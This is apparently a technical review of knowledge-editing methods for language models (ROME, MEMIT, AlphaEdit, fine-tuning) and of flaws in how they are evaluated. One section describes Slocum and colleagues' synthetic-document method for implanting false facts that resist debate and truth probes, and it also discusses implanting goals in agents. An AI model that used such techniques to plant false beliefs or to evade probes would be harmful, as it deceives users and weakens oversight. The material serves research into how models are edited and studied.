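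For example, suppose keys have two entries and C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so the old keys use the second entry more heavily. If k\* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0.25), and the denominator is 1.25. The new key receives the full change, v\* − Wk\*. An old key of (0, 1) receives 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent, of that change, and a key of (1, 0) receives 80 per cent. Without C, both would receive half. The formula shifts the disturbance towards directions that old keys seldom use, but can't remove it while the new key overlaps with old ones.

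### From one fact to thousands

ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, write its objective as

minimise λ Σ‖Ŵk₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ‖Ŵkₑ − vₑ‖²

The first sum runs over old keys k₀ and penalises any change in their outputs. The second runs over the new facts and penalises a failure to store them. A larger λ protects old memories more. ROME insists on storing the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a compromise, which also has a direct solution:

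Ŵ = W + RKₑᵀ(C₀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

Kₑ contains the new keys, R is the gap between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ is λ times the old keys' C. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection to MEMIT's objective. The projection removes any part of the update that would act on the old keys. If every old key in the two-entry example lay along (0, 1), the update would respond only to the first entry of a key, and no old output would change. This guarantee covers only the sample of old keys that the editor used to compute the projection.

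### The early picture

In *Learning to Edit*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on LLaMA2-Chat-7B, making one edit at a time. The table gives their results on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and is now mainly of historical interest. For the in-context edit, they put "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question.

| Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
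| ROME | 96.57 | 52.20 | 27.14 |
| MEMIT | 83.07 | 51.43 | 25.46 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 54.65 | 45.02 | 71.12 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 36.88 | 8.72 | 0.31 |
| In-context edit | 66.01 | 63.94 | 23.14 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model about a third of the new facts and ruined almost all of its answers to unrelated questions. Results this bad should have raised suspicion, because training repeatedly on a single short answer should at least teach that answer.

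In Meng and colleagues' original test of ROME on GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer succeeded on 99.6 per cent of ZsRE edits, compared with 99.8 per cent for ROME. When they later put 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7, fine-tuning 69.6 and ROME 21.0. They suggested that fine-tuning beat ROME because they had applied the fine-tuning objective only once but had to make ROME's edits one after another.

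### How the tests inflated success

The high scores for specialised editors were also misleading. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). The usual test, called teacher forcing, feeds the model the correct answer's tokens one by one and checks each prediction. The model therefore sees "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", even if it would have begun with a different name. The test also ignores anything the model would write beyond the length of the correct answer.

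Yang, Sun and colleagues instead let the model write its own answer until it stopped, and had a second language model judge the result. On Llama 2 7B Chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual tests. ROME's rate fell from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent and MEMIT's from 92.9 to 55.2. The rate for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains one layer on the whole answer, fell from 100 to 61.1 per cent, which was still slightly higher than the other two.

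They then changed one part of the test at a time on Llama 3 8B. These figures are for prompts that put an instruction before the question.

| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop feeding the model correct tokens | 93.0 → 85.1 | 90.7 → 78.6 | 93.7 → 80.0 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 78.3 → 55.6 | 70.4 → 52.9 | 75.1 → 52.8 |

For all three methods, cutting answers short hid more failures than teacher forcing did, though the paper's abstract emphasizes teacher forcing. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

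The Röntgen answer is a failure for users, but it doesn't show that the edit failed to store the fact. It happened because earlier editing code had trained models on answers without the token that marks the end of a text, as some of the same researchers note in a follow-up. Part of the fall from 96 to 38.5 per cent is therefore due to faulty implementations and not to a limit of the methods.

Performance was far worse when Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time. FT-M still answered 40.5 per cent of the edited questions correctly on average, but it badly damaged answers to unrelated questions. The other methods averaged below 3 per cent. The paper's text gives 9.3 per cent for them, but that average includes FT-M. MEMIT did best when it received all the facts in one batch, but even then fewer than 30 per cent of the edits succeeded. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual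 and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an earlier study that tested GPT-J on other questions, reports that MEMIT collapsed after about 1,400 successive edits.

Locality scores also have problems, because many tests compare the edited model's answers with reference answers rather than with its answers before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct on 2,000 ZsRE questions. Its answers matched the reference on only about 33 per cent of them. On the rest, the model still got 37.6 per cent of the tokens right under teacher forcing, because many tokens are easy to guess from the reference tokens before them. After "Massachusetts", for instance, a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

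Liu and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on preserving old outputs, and found that the usual locality scores correlated only weakly with it. They recommend measuring how much the model's own probabilities change. In the older test with 10,000 facts, MEMIT scored only 26.6 on locality, but the unedited GPT-J had scored 27.0. The low score reflects errors GPT-J made before editing, and such an insensitive test could also have missed real damage.

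### Why fine-tuning had looked weak

The same follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), explains much of fine-tuning's poor record. It found that existing code trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. The paper calls this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means it goes through the whole set of examples several times and usually averages each update over a small batch.

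To test the effect of training order, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 ZsRE facts in five groups of 200. After depth-first training, the model answered 96 per cent of the last group correctly but only 51 per cent of the first, so later facts had overwritten earlier ones. After breadth-first training, it answered at least 97 per cent of every group correctly. Over all 1,000 facts, switching to breadth-first training raised the success rate of FT-M from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent and that of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent.

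Another older method, FT-L, stayed near zero because it trains only on the last token of the answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model gets no training to produce the start of the name.

Breadth-first training alone still left the model much worse at other tasks, with FT-M's average on five general tests falling from 57.3 before editing to 39.3. Averaging each update over a batch of facts recovered much of the loss, apparently because updates based on single facts change the weights erratically. Yang, Tang and colleagues then tried 160 combinations of layer and component in Llama 3 and chose one matrix in layer 22. They call the method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

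The table gives results after 3,000 ZsRE edits, and its first three columns are for Llama 3 8B. The models generated their own answers, and the researchers added the missing end-of-text token for every method. RLEdit trains a second network to predict weight changes, while UltraEdit computes them with simple linear algebra.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase | General ability | Edit success, Mistral 7B | Edit success, Qwen2.5 7B |
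|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.3 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |

Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF always had the highest edit success, leading the next-best method by an average of 33.7 points. Its results on reworded questions were less consistent. On CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, it scored 33.2 with Llama, while MEMIT scored 48.5. CounterFact tests rewording by putting irrelevant text before the original question, and MEMIT trains with random text in that position. When Yang, Tang and colleagues trained LocFT-BF with the same kind of text, its score rose to 50.9.

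With 100,000 ZsRE facts, LocFT-BF kept near-perfect edit success on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while the general abilities of models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. On Qwen2.5 72B, 99.8 per cent of 100,000 edits succeeded, and general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. But the model gave the edited answer to only 57.6 per cent of reworded questions, so many of the edits depended on the original wording.

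The size of the lead is less certain than which method is ahead. Yang, Tang and colleagues used ZsRE facts to choose where to apply their own method in each model, but took most settings for the rival methods from the published code. AlphaEdit scored 64.5 on Llama but only about 3 on the other two models, which looks more like the result of unsuitable settings than a basic limit of the method. If so, this comparison underrates the rival methods, much as earlier comparisons underrated fine-tuning.

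LocFT-BF also has the advantage of training on the whole set of facts repeatedly, while an editor such as AlphaEdit processes each batch once. Yang, Tang and colleagues nonetheless describe their largest test as 100,000 sequential edits. They argue that real edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and that a user can add new facts to the old ones and train again. At their reported 0.27 seconds per edit, training on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes, which would suit daily updates but not a correction that has to take effect at once.

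### Longer texts

Much of what people want to teach a model doesn't fit into a subject, a relation and an object. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) compares methods for teaching long, free-form answers. Its fine-tuning method updates one matrix, trains on every token of the answer and uses the model's normal chat format. The strongest competing method was AnyEdit, a locate-then-edit method that works through a long answer in chunks.

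The table shows word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100, for Llama 3 8B Instruct on one of the two datasets. The first two columns compare the model's answer with the new text. The last compares its answers on other subjects before and after the edit.

| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.9 |
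| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.8 | 25.9 | 63.1 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit barely changed the answers, which is unsurprising because they are designed to edit a short object such as "Paris". AnyEdit learned the text almost perfectly, but fine-tuning generalized much better to reworded questions. The AnyEdit paper had reported a higher score of 85.8 on reworded questions, though that is still well below 97.1.

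Fine-tuning also did worse than AnyEdit at preserving answers that should not have changed, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Word overlap exaggerates the damage, since a model can reword an answer without changing any facts, but this should affect both methods. Fine-tuning's higher overall average therefore depends on giving equal weight to learning, rewording and preservation. Someone who cares mostly about preservation might choose AnyEdit.

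Training only on the last token again made the results much worse. On the other dataset, Xiong and colleagues got an overall word-overlap score of 21.6 when they trained on the last token and 71.3 when they trained on all of the tokens. They chose their settings on that dataset with Llama, so the result there may be somewhat optimistic. But fine-tuning also had the best overall score on the dataset in the table and on Qwen2.5 7B.

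### Facts that follow from the edited fact

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its answers about the tower's country, its time zone and the language on its signs should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether related facts change in this way. In its tests, methods that change the weights often failed to make related facts consistent with the new one, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

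The tests by Jiang and colleagues mostly agree. They measured portability, the score on questions that follow from the edited ones, on three datasets with LLaMA2-Chat-7B and Qwen-Chat-7B. The in-context edit beat ROME by 7 to 21 points in five of the six comparisons and trailed by half a point in the sixth. ROME had higher edit success in all six. On ZsRE with LLaMA2, ROME scored 96.57 for edit success but 52.20 for portability, while the in-context edit scored 66.01 and 63.94.

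A likely reason is that ROME optimises v\* to produce one answer, "Paris". That objective doesn't require the vector to encode anything else that would be true of a tower in Paris. A model given the new fact in its prompt can combine it with other information it has learned about Paris when computing the answer.

It is odd that a model answers correctly only 66 per cent of the time when the prompt contains the answer. The "Imagine that" wording may be part of the reason, as Jiang and colleagues tried no other. They also fine-tuned the models on 60,000 examples of when to use a stated fact and when to ignore it. On ZsRE, this raised LLaMA2's edit success with a fact in the prompt to 99.91, portability to 78.98 and locality from 23.14 to 71.78. Some of the training examples came from the training sets of the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of question.

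With thousands of in-context edits, a search program must pick out the relevant ones for each prompt. Jiang and colleagues retrieve the three most similar to the question. This can fail when the question doesn't resemble the edit, which is common for questions about facts that follow indirectly from the edit.

The main tests of LocFT-BF did not measure portability, so they don't show that it outperforms locate-then-edit methods on the consequences of edited facts. Repeating a question and its answer, even in the right order, may teach the model little about those consequences. Different tests are needed to find out whether a model will reason from an implanted fact or defend it when challenged.

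### Locate-then-edit as two-step fine-tuning

Gupta and colleagues argue that locate-then-edit methods are an unusual form of fine-tuning. Both approaches change the weights and optimise the probability of the same answer. Ordinary fine-tuning applies gradient descent directly to the weights, while ROME and its successors apply it to an activation and then fit the weights to that activation by least squares.

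The first step is also a form of activation steering, because the difference v\* − Wk\* is a trained steering vector that acts at one token. The second step writes this vector into the weights, so the model adds it in proportion to how well the current key matches the subject's key. In the two-entry example, the steering strength was 1 for the new key and 0.2 for the old key (0, 1). ROME thus combines three of the families that this comparison treats as separate.

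Gupta and colleagues support their argument by showing that these methods overfit, as fine-tuning often does. An unedited Llama 3 8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to facts it has learned. After editing, the new facts had a probability of 0.77 with MEMIT, 0.75 with AlphaEdit and 0.99 with a batched version of ROME. Stopping training early is a common remedy for overfitting, so the researchers stopped the gradient step once the new answer was the most probable token in every context. This raised AlphaEdit's success rate after 10,000 edits from 72.7 to 88.4 per cent and its score on reworded questions from 63.4 to 82.1.

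That makes it harder to say what locating a fact contributes. When Yang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of their three models, the models could learn the new facts nearly perfectly through almost any layer or component. The choice of location mainly affected how well the edits held up when prompts were reworded and how much general ability the models kept. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found no statistical relation between the layers causal tracing identified and the success of edits at those layers. The tracing experiments may still be right about where a model recalls a fact, because the model can learn to override the fact somewhere else.

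The clearest remaining difference is that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit explicitly protect old memories. They use a sample of old keys to calculate which changes will disturb the fewest outputs. LocFT-BF has no term for this and relies on small batches and a well-chosen matrix, which preserved general ability at least as well in most of its tests. A researcher could add a similar penalty to fine-tuning, so even this difference is a design choice.

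ROME requires a named subject and a short object, while fine-tuning accepts any text. The methods also differ in speed. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT, which solves for the weights directly, took about 10 seconds per edit, while LocFT-BF, which trains them, took 0.27 seconds. MEMIT is slower in part because it runs a separate gradient search for every fact.

A single ROME edit leaves a distinctive trace. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the edit's rank-one form can reveal the edited layer, and how the edited weights can reveal which relation changed. MEMIT's update for a large batch of facts can have a much higher rank, so a rank-one signature doesn't distinguish locate-then-edit methods as a group from fine-tuning.

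## Whether an implanted fact survives reasoning, challenge and further training

A model can answer every question in an editing benchmark correctly and still go back to the old fact when it writes a recipe or checks its own work. Further training might also erase the edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a language model and tested whether it would use and defend them. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated data.

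### Belief depth and three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues measure "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A deep belief affects how the model handles related tasks, withstands challenge and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations. "Belief" here means only these measurable properties.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

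| Grade | Facts | Example | Conflict with what the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but is technically wrong |
| Before the model's training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
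| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | No conflict |

Their running example is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They grade this claim as egregious.

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description included background, consequences, and answers to questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether the year would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

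For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, making them as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, the locate-then-edit method that limits the effect of its changes on a sample of existing memories. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles. It then proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers generated 40,000 documents per fact, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained the model on the mixture with LoRA.

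Each synthetic document begins with a tag that the model is not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The 40,000 documents, at about 500 tokens each, total 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per fact to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

### Using the fact in other tasks

If a model has really absorbed the false baking temperature, it should use it without a reminder. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three ways:

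- In practical tasks, the model might write code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe.
- Causal questions cover consequences of the fact without mentioning it, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens.
- Rough estimates involve quantities that the fact would change, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the rate of implanted belief is

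rate = F / (F + T)

where F and T are the numbers of answers that fit the false and true versions. If 30 answers out of 100 fit the false version, 10 fit the true one and 60 are ambiguous, the rate is 75 per cent. The instructions to the judge also differed. In causal questions, an answer that didn't mention the false fact usually counted as true, while in estimates it counted as ambiguous. The same rate can therefore mean different things in different tests.

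After either prompting or document fine-tuning, models often used the implanted fact in practical tasks, except when the fact was egregious. Both methods also influenced the models' answers to causal questions and their estimates. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. The success of document fine-tuning is more surprising than that of prompting, because nothing in its training looked like a request to write code or plan a budget.

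For events after the cutoff, the unmodified model also tended to favour the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so it seemed more likely that they had not happened. Results for this grade are therefore weak evidence about the methods.

The judge may also give credit for mentioning a fact that has no effect on the answer. In one published example, the false fact was an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios. The models then estimated the tuition revenue from certain university programmes in psychology and finance. The document-trained model cited the theory as a source of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, nearly the same as the AlphaEdit model, which did not mention the theory. A single set of answers can't show what caused the difference.

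Another experiment shows that recall is a poor guide to this kind of generality. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate the texts. At one extreme, every text paraphrased the same description. Variety had little effect on how well models answered direct questions about the fact, but models trained on varied texts did much better on causal questions and practical tasks.

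### Self-scrutiny, debate and evidence

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness by comparing the model's answers to ordinary questions with its answers under three kinds of pressure. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

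Prompted models often stopped asserting the fact under this pressure. In the Kansas example, the prompted model first answered that the amendment had passed. When asked to find the error, it correctly answered that 59 per cent of voters had rejected it. The document-trained model raised a minor objection about whether courts were still blocking the resulting ban, but repeated that the amendment had passed. AlphaEdit again did poorly.

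Prompting breaks down when the input also tells the model to doubt the false fact, because the false fact appears only in the input and the weights still contain the original. Document fine-tuning changes what the model produces when it relies on its weights.

Implanted facts of the egregious grade held up less well, and a model could treat the same fact as true in one setting and false in another. A model trained on the false inverse-cube law of gravity applied it in physics problems, but identified it as false when it had to criticise a text stating it. The model could still use its original knowledge, at least for some kinds of question.

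A model might also resist challenge because it has learned to pretend. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but affirmed the fact less often when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also affirmed the fact far less often than the document-trained model did, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. Document fine-tuning therefore does more than teach the model to pretend.

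The training documents did not have to look reliable. When the researchers began each one with a warning that it was synthetic and false, only the egregious facts became harder to implant. Training on conversations in which the model was explicitly told to pretend, however, prevented implantation. "Belief" is a slightly misleading word for the effect of the labelled documents, since a person who read 40,000 articles marked as false would probably not come to believe them.

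More reasoning made almost no difference to whether the implanted facts survived. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning in four ways. The model switched between the true and false versions partway through in at most about 10 per cent of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself. This is a modest amount, and a model trained to question its own assumptions might make better use of more tokens.

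Contrary evidence weakened the implanted fact more than argument did. In the published Kansas debates, the opponent attacked the story as implausible but never gave the real result. In another test, the model ran as a simulated agent, and a web search that returned a detailed account of the true version greatly reduced its use of the false fact. But a search result supporting the false version shifted an unmodified model toward it about as much. The models seem to be strongly influenced by any authoritative text in their input, so an agent with web access could easily stop using an implanted fact, even one that survives debate.

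### Truth probes

The remaining test looks for signs of belief inside the model using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the end of 200 true and false statements about ordinary topics, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, then applied it to the implanted facts. For cakes, the implant succeeds if the probe classifies "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

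Document fine-tuning and prompting both succeeded on most facts, except the most egregious ones. The paper's introduction describes prompted facts as internally distinct from genuine knowledge, but this probe didn't separate the two well. When the researchers told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's rate fell more for prompting than for document fine-tuning.

In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. They then trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The true implants matter because without them the probe could simply learn to recognise facts that came from synthetic documents.

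This probe correctly identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted by document fine-tuning, it missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The misses on later events are weak evidence of deep belief, because the model had never learned anything that contradicted those events, so a probe could detect their falsity only through some quirk of the training documents. The three earlier misses are stronger evidence, since the model had probably seen the true version.

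When the probe does classify an implanted fact as false, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to interpret the probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal or surprising something is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text did, so the probe may have picked up their style. Asking the trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact, probably for the same reason.

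*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on documents about one false fact biases its activations towards that fact. The bias shrinks when the training data includes fewer of these documents or more unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues found the bias even when the model was processing ordinary web pages. Genuine knowledge, by contrast, does not normally affect how a model processes unrelated text.

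### How fair the comparison was

AlphaEdit was designed to change the object of a short sentence, but Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant a story with many parts. They split each story into single-sentence claims and had Claude rewrite every claim in the form AlphaEdit requires, such as changing "350°F" to "450°F" at the end of a sentence about the best temperature for baking cakes. They experimented with the wording and tried many rewrites of each claim, but the extra rewrites didn't consistently improve the results.

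They blame a conflict between context and brevity. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent" doesn't identify the amendment. A longer sentence does, but AlphaEdit takes its key from the activation at the subject's last token, which also carries information from all the words before it. The edit may then attach the new fact to that particular wording instead of the subject.

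These efforts show that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a long story, but not how deeply it implants the kind of facts it was made for. A fairer test would use every method to implant a set of one-sentence facts, then apply the same challenges to each. It should also include other editors and careful tuning, since AlphaEdit's results in earlier tests varied greatly between models.

The amount of data differed even more than the form of the facts. Document fine-tuning used 20 million tokens per fact, while a system prompt might have a few hundred. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed less than this, with belief typically appearing between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. When they repeated 2,000 documents to fill the usual number of training steps, plausible facts did as well as before, but belief in a false claim about programmers' comments fell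 from 80 to 50 per cent on direct questions.

The rank of the weight change mattered less. After one pass through the documents, a rank-1 LoRA did much worse than the standard rank-64 LoRA, but after ten passes it also implanted the facts strongly. Rank-1 changes to the weight matrices, each the same rank as a single ROME edit, can therefore implant a robust false fact if the training is varied and long enough.

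The researchers also tried prompts with more material. One had 20 example exchanges, eight of which supported the false fact, and another contained the whole description. Both did worse than document fine-tuning. This model's prompt can't hold 20 million tokens, so the amount of data can't be matched exactly. But more text might not help, since the model could still disregard it when told to.

The researchers also developed their document method on Llama 3 70B, which gave the strongest results of the open models they tried. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 sometimes scored about 20 per cent lower on two harder measures of direct belief. The method still worked across models of 1 to 72 billion weights, and belief in the false facts was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. The probability a model assigned to the false version before training predicted success better than model size did,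 and explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures.

### Edits after unrelated fine-tuning

Unlike a challenge in conversation, further training changes a model's weights, and developers often train a model again after editing it. Cheng and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. They then fine-tuned the edited models on commonsense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits.

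The table shows edit success on ZsRE questions after 10,000 edits. The two low-rank figures are for LoRA and DoRA, but they are not labeled individually because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which.

| Model | Editor | Before | After low-rank fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.6 | 66.5 and 67.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 50.0 and 23.6 | 74.6 |
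| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 62.6 | 20.3 and 20.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 62.3 | 25.8 and 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 48.6 | 48.6 and 48.2 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 84.3 | 46.0 and 45.4 | 24.4 |

Most edits decayed after fine-tuning, but the amount depended heavily on the model, the editing method and the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning removed an average of 74 per cent of the original success rate on Llama 2 and less than 5 per cent on GPT-J, across sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT's edits to GPT2-XL succeeded slightly more often after full fine-tuning. MEND's success on 1,000 ZsRE facts fell by about 18 points on all four models after fine-tuning with DoRA, for example from 82.2 to 63.4 on Llama 3.1.

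AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores facts along directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them without increasing the training error. This explanation is doubtful because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along directions that appear in the matrix's inputs, so it should leave unused directions unchanged. LoRA might still change them because its matrix A starts with random values. Changes in other layers could also stop an edit from working.

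On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Edits to GPT-J mostly survived by this looser standard. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both kept success rates of about 98 per cent or higher after every kind of fine-tuning. GPT-J also scored up to 14 points lower after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, than after the commonsense questions.

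When fine-tuning erased an edit, the original answer did not always return. One model's answer to where the engraver Laurent Cars had worked was "Paris" before the edit, "Philadelphia" after it and "London" after fine-tuning. In the few examples that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, fine-tuning tended to erase edits to rare words but not edits to common words such as "English".

Two of the paper's more striking results are unreliable. It reports a flip ratio, the share of successful edits that later fail, which reaches 25.27 per cent for AlphaEdit on GPT-J. But some of these ratios are arithmetically impossible. For GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the paper gives a flip ratio of 22.39 per cent, when it could be at most about 6 per cent. The success rate fell by only 4.8 points from 99.1 per cent, and because fewer than 1 per cent of the edits had failed to begin with,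 newly successful edits could have offset very few losses.

It also concludes that fine-tuning only some layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, it reports edit success rates of 57.8 per cent after tuning only the edited layers, 60.3 per cent after tuning only the others and 90.55 per cent after tuning all layers. However, the main results give the same 90.55 per cent figure for GPT2-XL, and put Llama 2's success rate after tuning all layers at between 49 and 57 per cent. On those figures, tuning only some layers would not remove more edits than tuning all of them.

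Cheng and colleagues did not test facts implanted with synthetic documents, so their results don't show how long such facts would last. A fact that appeared in thousands of training contexts might be harder to overwrite than one attached to a single key, but this is only a guess. An obvious way to test it would be to implant the same facts with documents and with AlphaEdit, fine-tune both models on the same unrelated data, and repeat the tests of belief depth. The experiment should also measure whether the models retain genuine facts of similar rarity, because further training can make a model forget those too.

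### Testing an implanted goal

Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs and left values and other normative beliefs to later work. Their tests could be adapted to agents, such as the hypothetical one edited to fetch blue blocks instead of red ones. Putting the blue block behind a door, or making the agent find a key first, would test the edit's generality.

An agent that can't read can't debate, so the challenge has to come from its surroundings. The researchers could put a red block much closer than the blue one, or move the agent off its route partway, and see whether it still reached the blue block.

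The probe test needs more adjustment, because a goal is neither true nor false. For the maze agent, a researcher could train one probe to predict whether it will go to the cheese or the corner, and another to detect whether cheese is present. The researcher would then subtract the cheese vector and run both probes on layers after the edited one. If the second probe no longer detected cheese, the edit would have kept information about the cheese from reaching the rest of the network. If the second probe still detected cheese and the first predicted the corner, the edit would have changed what the agent does about cheese, as retraining presumably would. The researcher would compare both probes' results with those from copies of the agent retrained to ignore cheese.

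Further training can test whether a goal written into the weights persists, but a steering vector is harder to assess because it stays the same while training changes the network around it. A researcher would have to train the agent on an unrelated skill, add the old vector again and check whether it still had the same effect.

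## Measurements of side effects on other abilities

A steered model may show the intended behaviour but also get worse at mathematics, comply with dangerous requests or refuse harmless ones. AxBench's score reflects these side effects only if they make the answers less fluent or less relevant to the question, and locality tests of edited facts mainly check whether other facts have changed. Broader tests have since shown that steering usually has worse side effects than a well-written prompt, and that steering every token causes much of the damage.

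### Comparing methods at the same effect

A trade-off curve plots a method's intended effect against the model's loss of other abilities, with one point for each strength, so a reader can compare methods at the same level of effect.

Suppose method A loses 2 points of accuracy at an effect of 0.5, 6 points at 1.0 and 20 points at 1.5. Method B loses 3 points at an effect of 1.0 and can't produce a larger effect. At their highest strengths, A loses about seven times as much accuracy as B, but at an effect of 1.0 it loses only twice as much. Only A can reach 1.5, so someone who needs that much effect has to accept the 20-point loss.

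A prompt usually gives a single point to compare with the steering curve. If steering causes a greater loss in other abilities for the same effect, the prompt is the better choice at that effect strength. One method dominates another if it has both a stronger effect and a smaller loss.

### Eleven side effects at once

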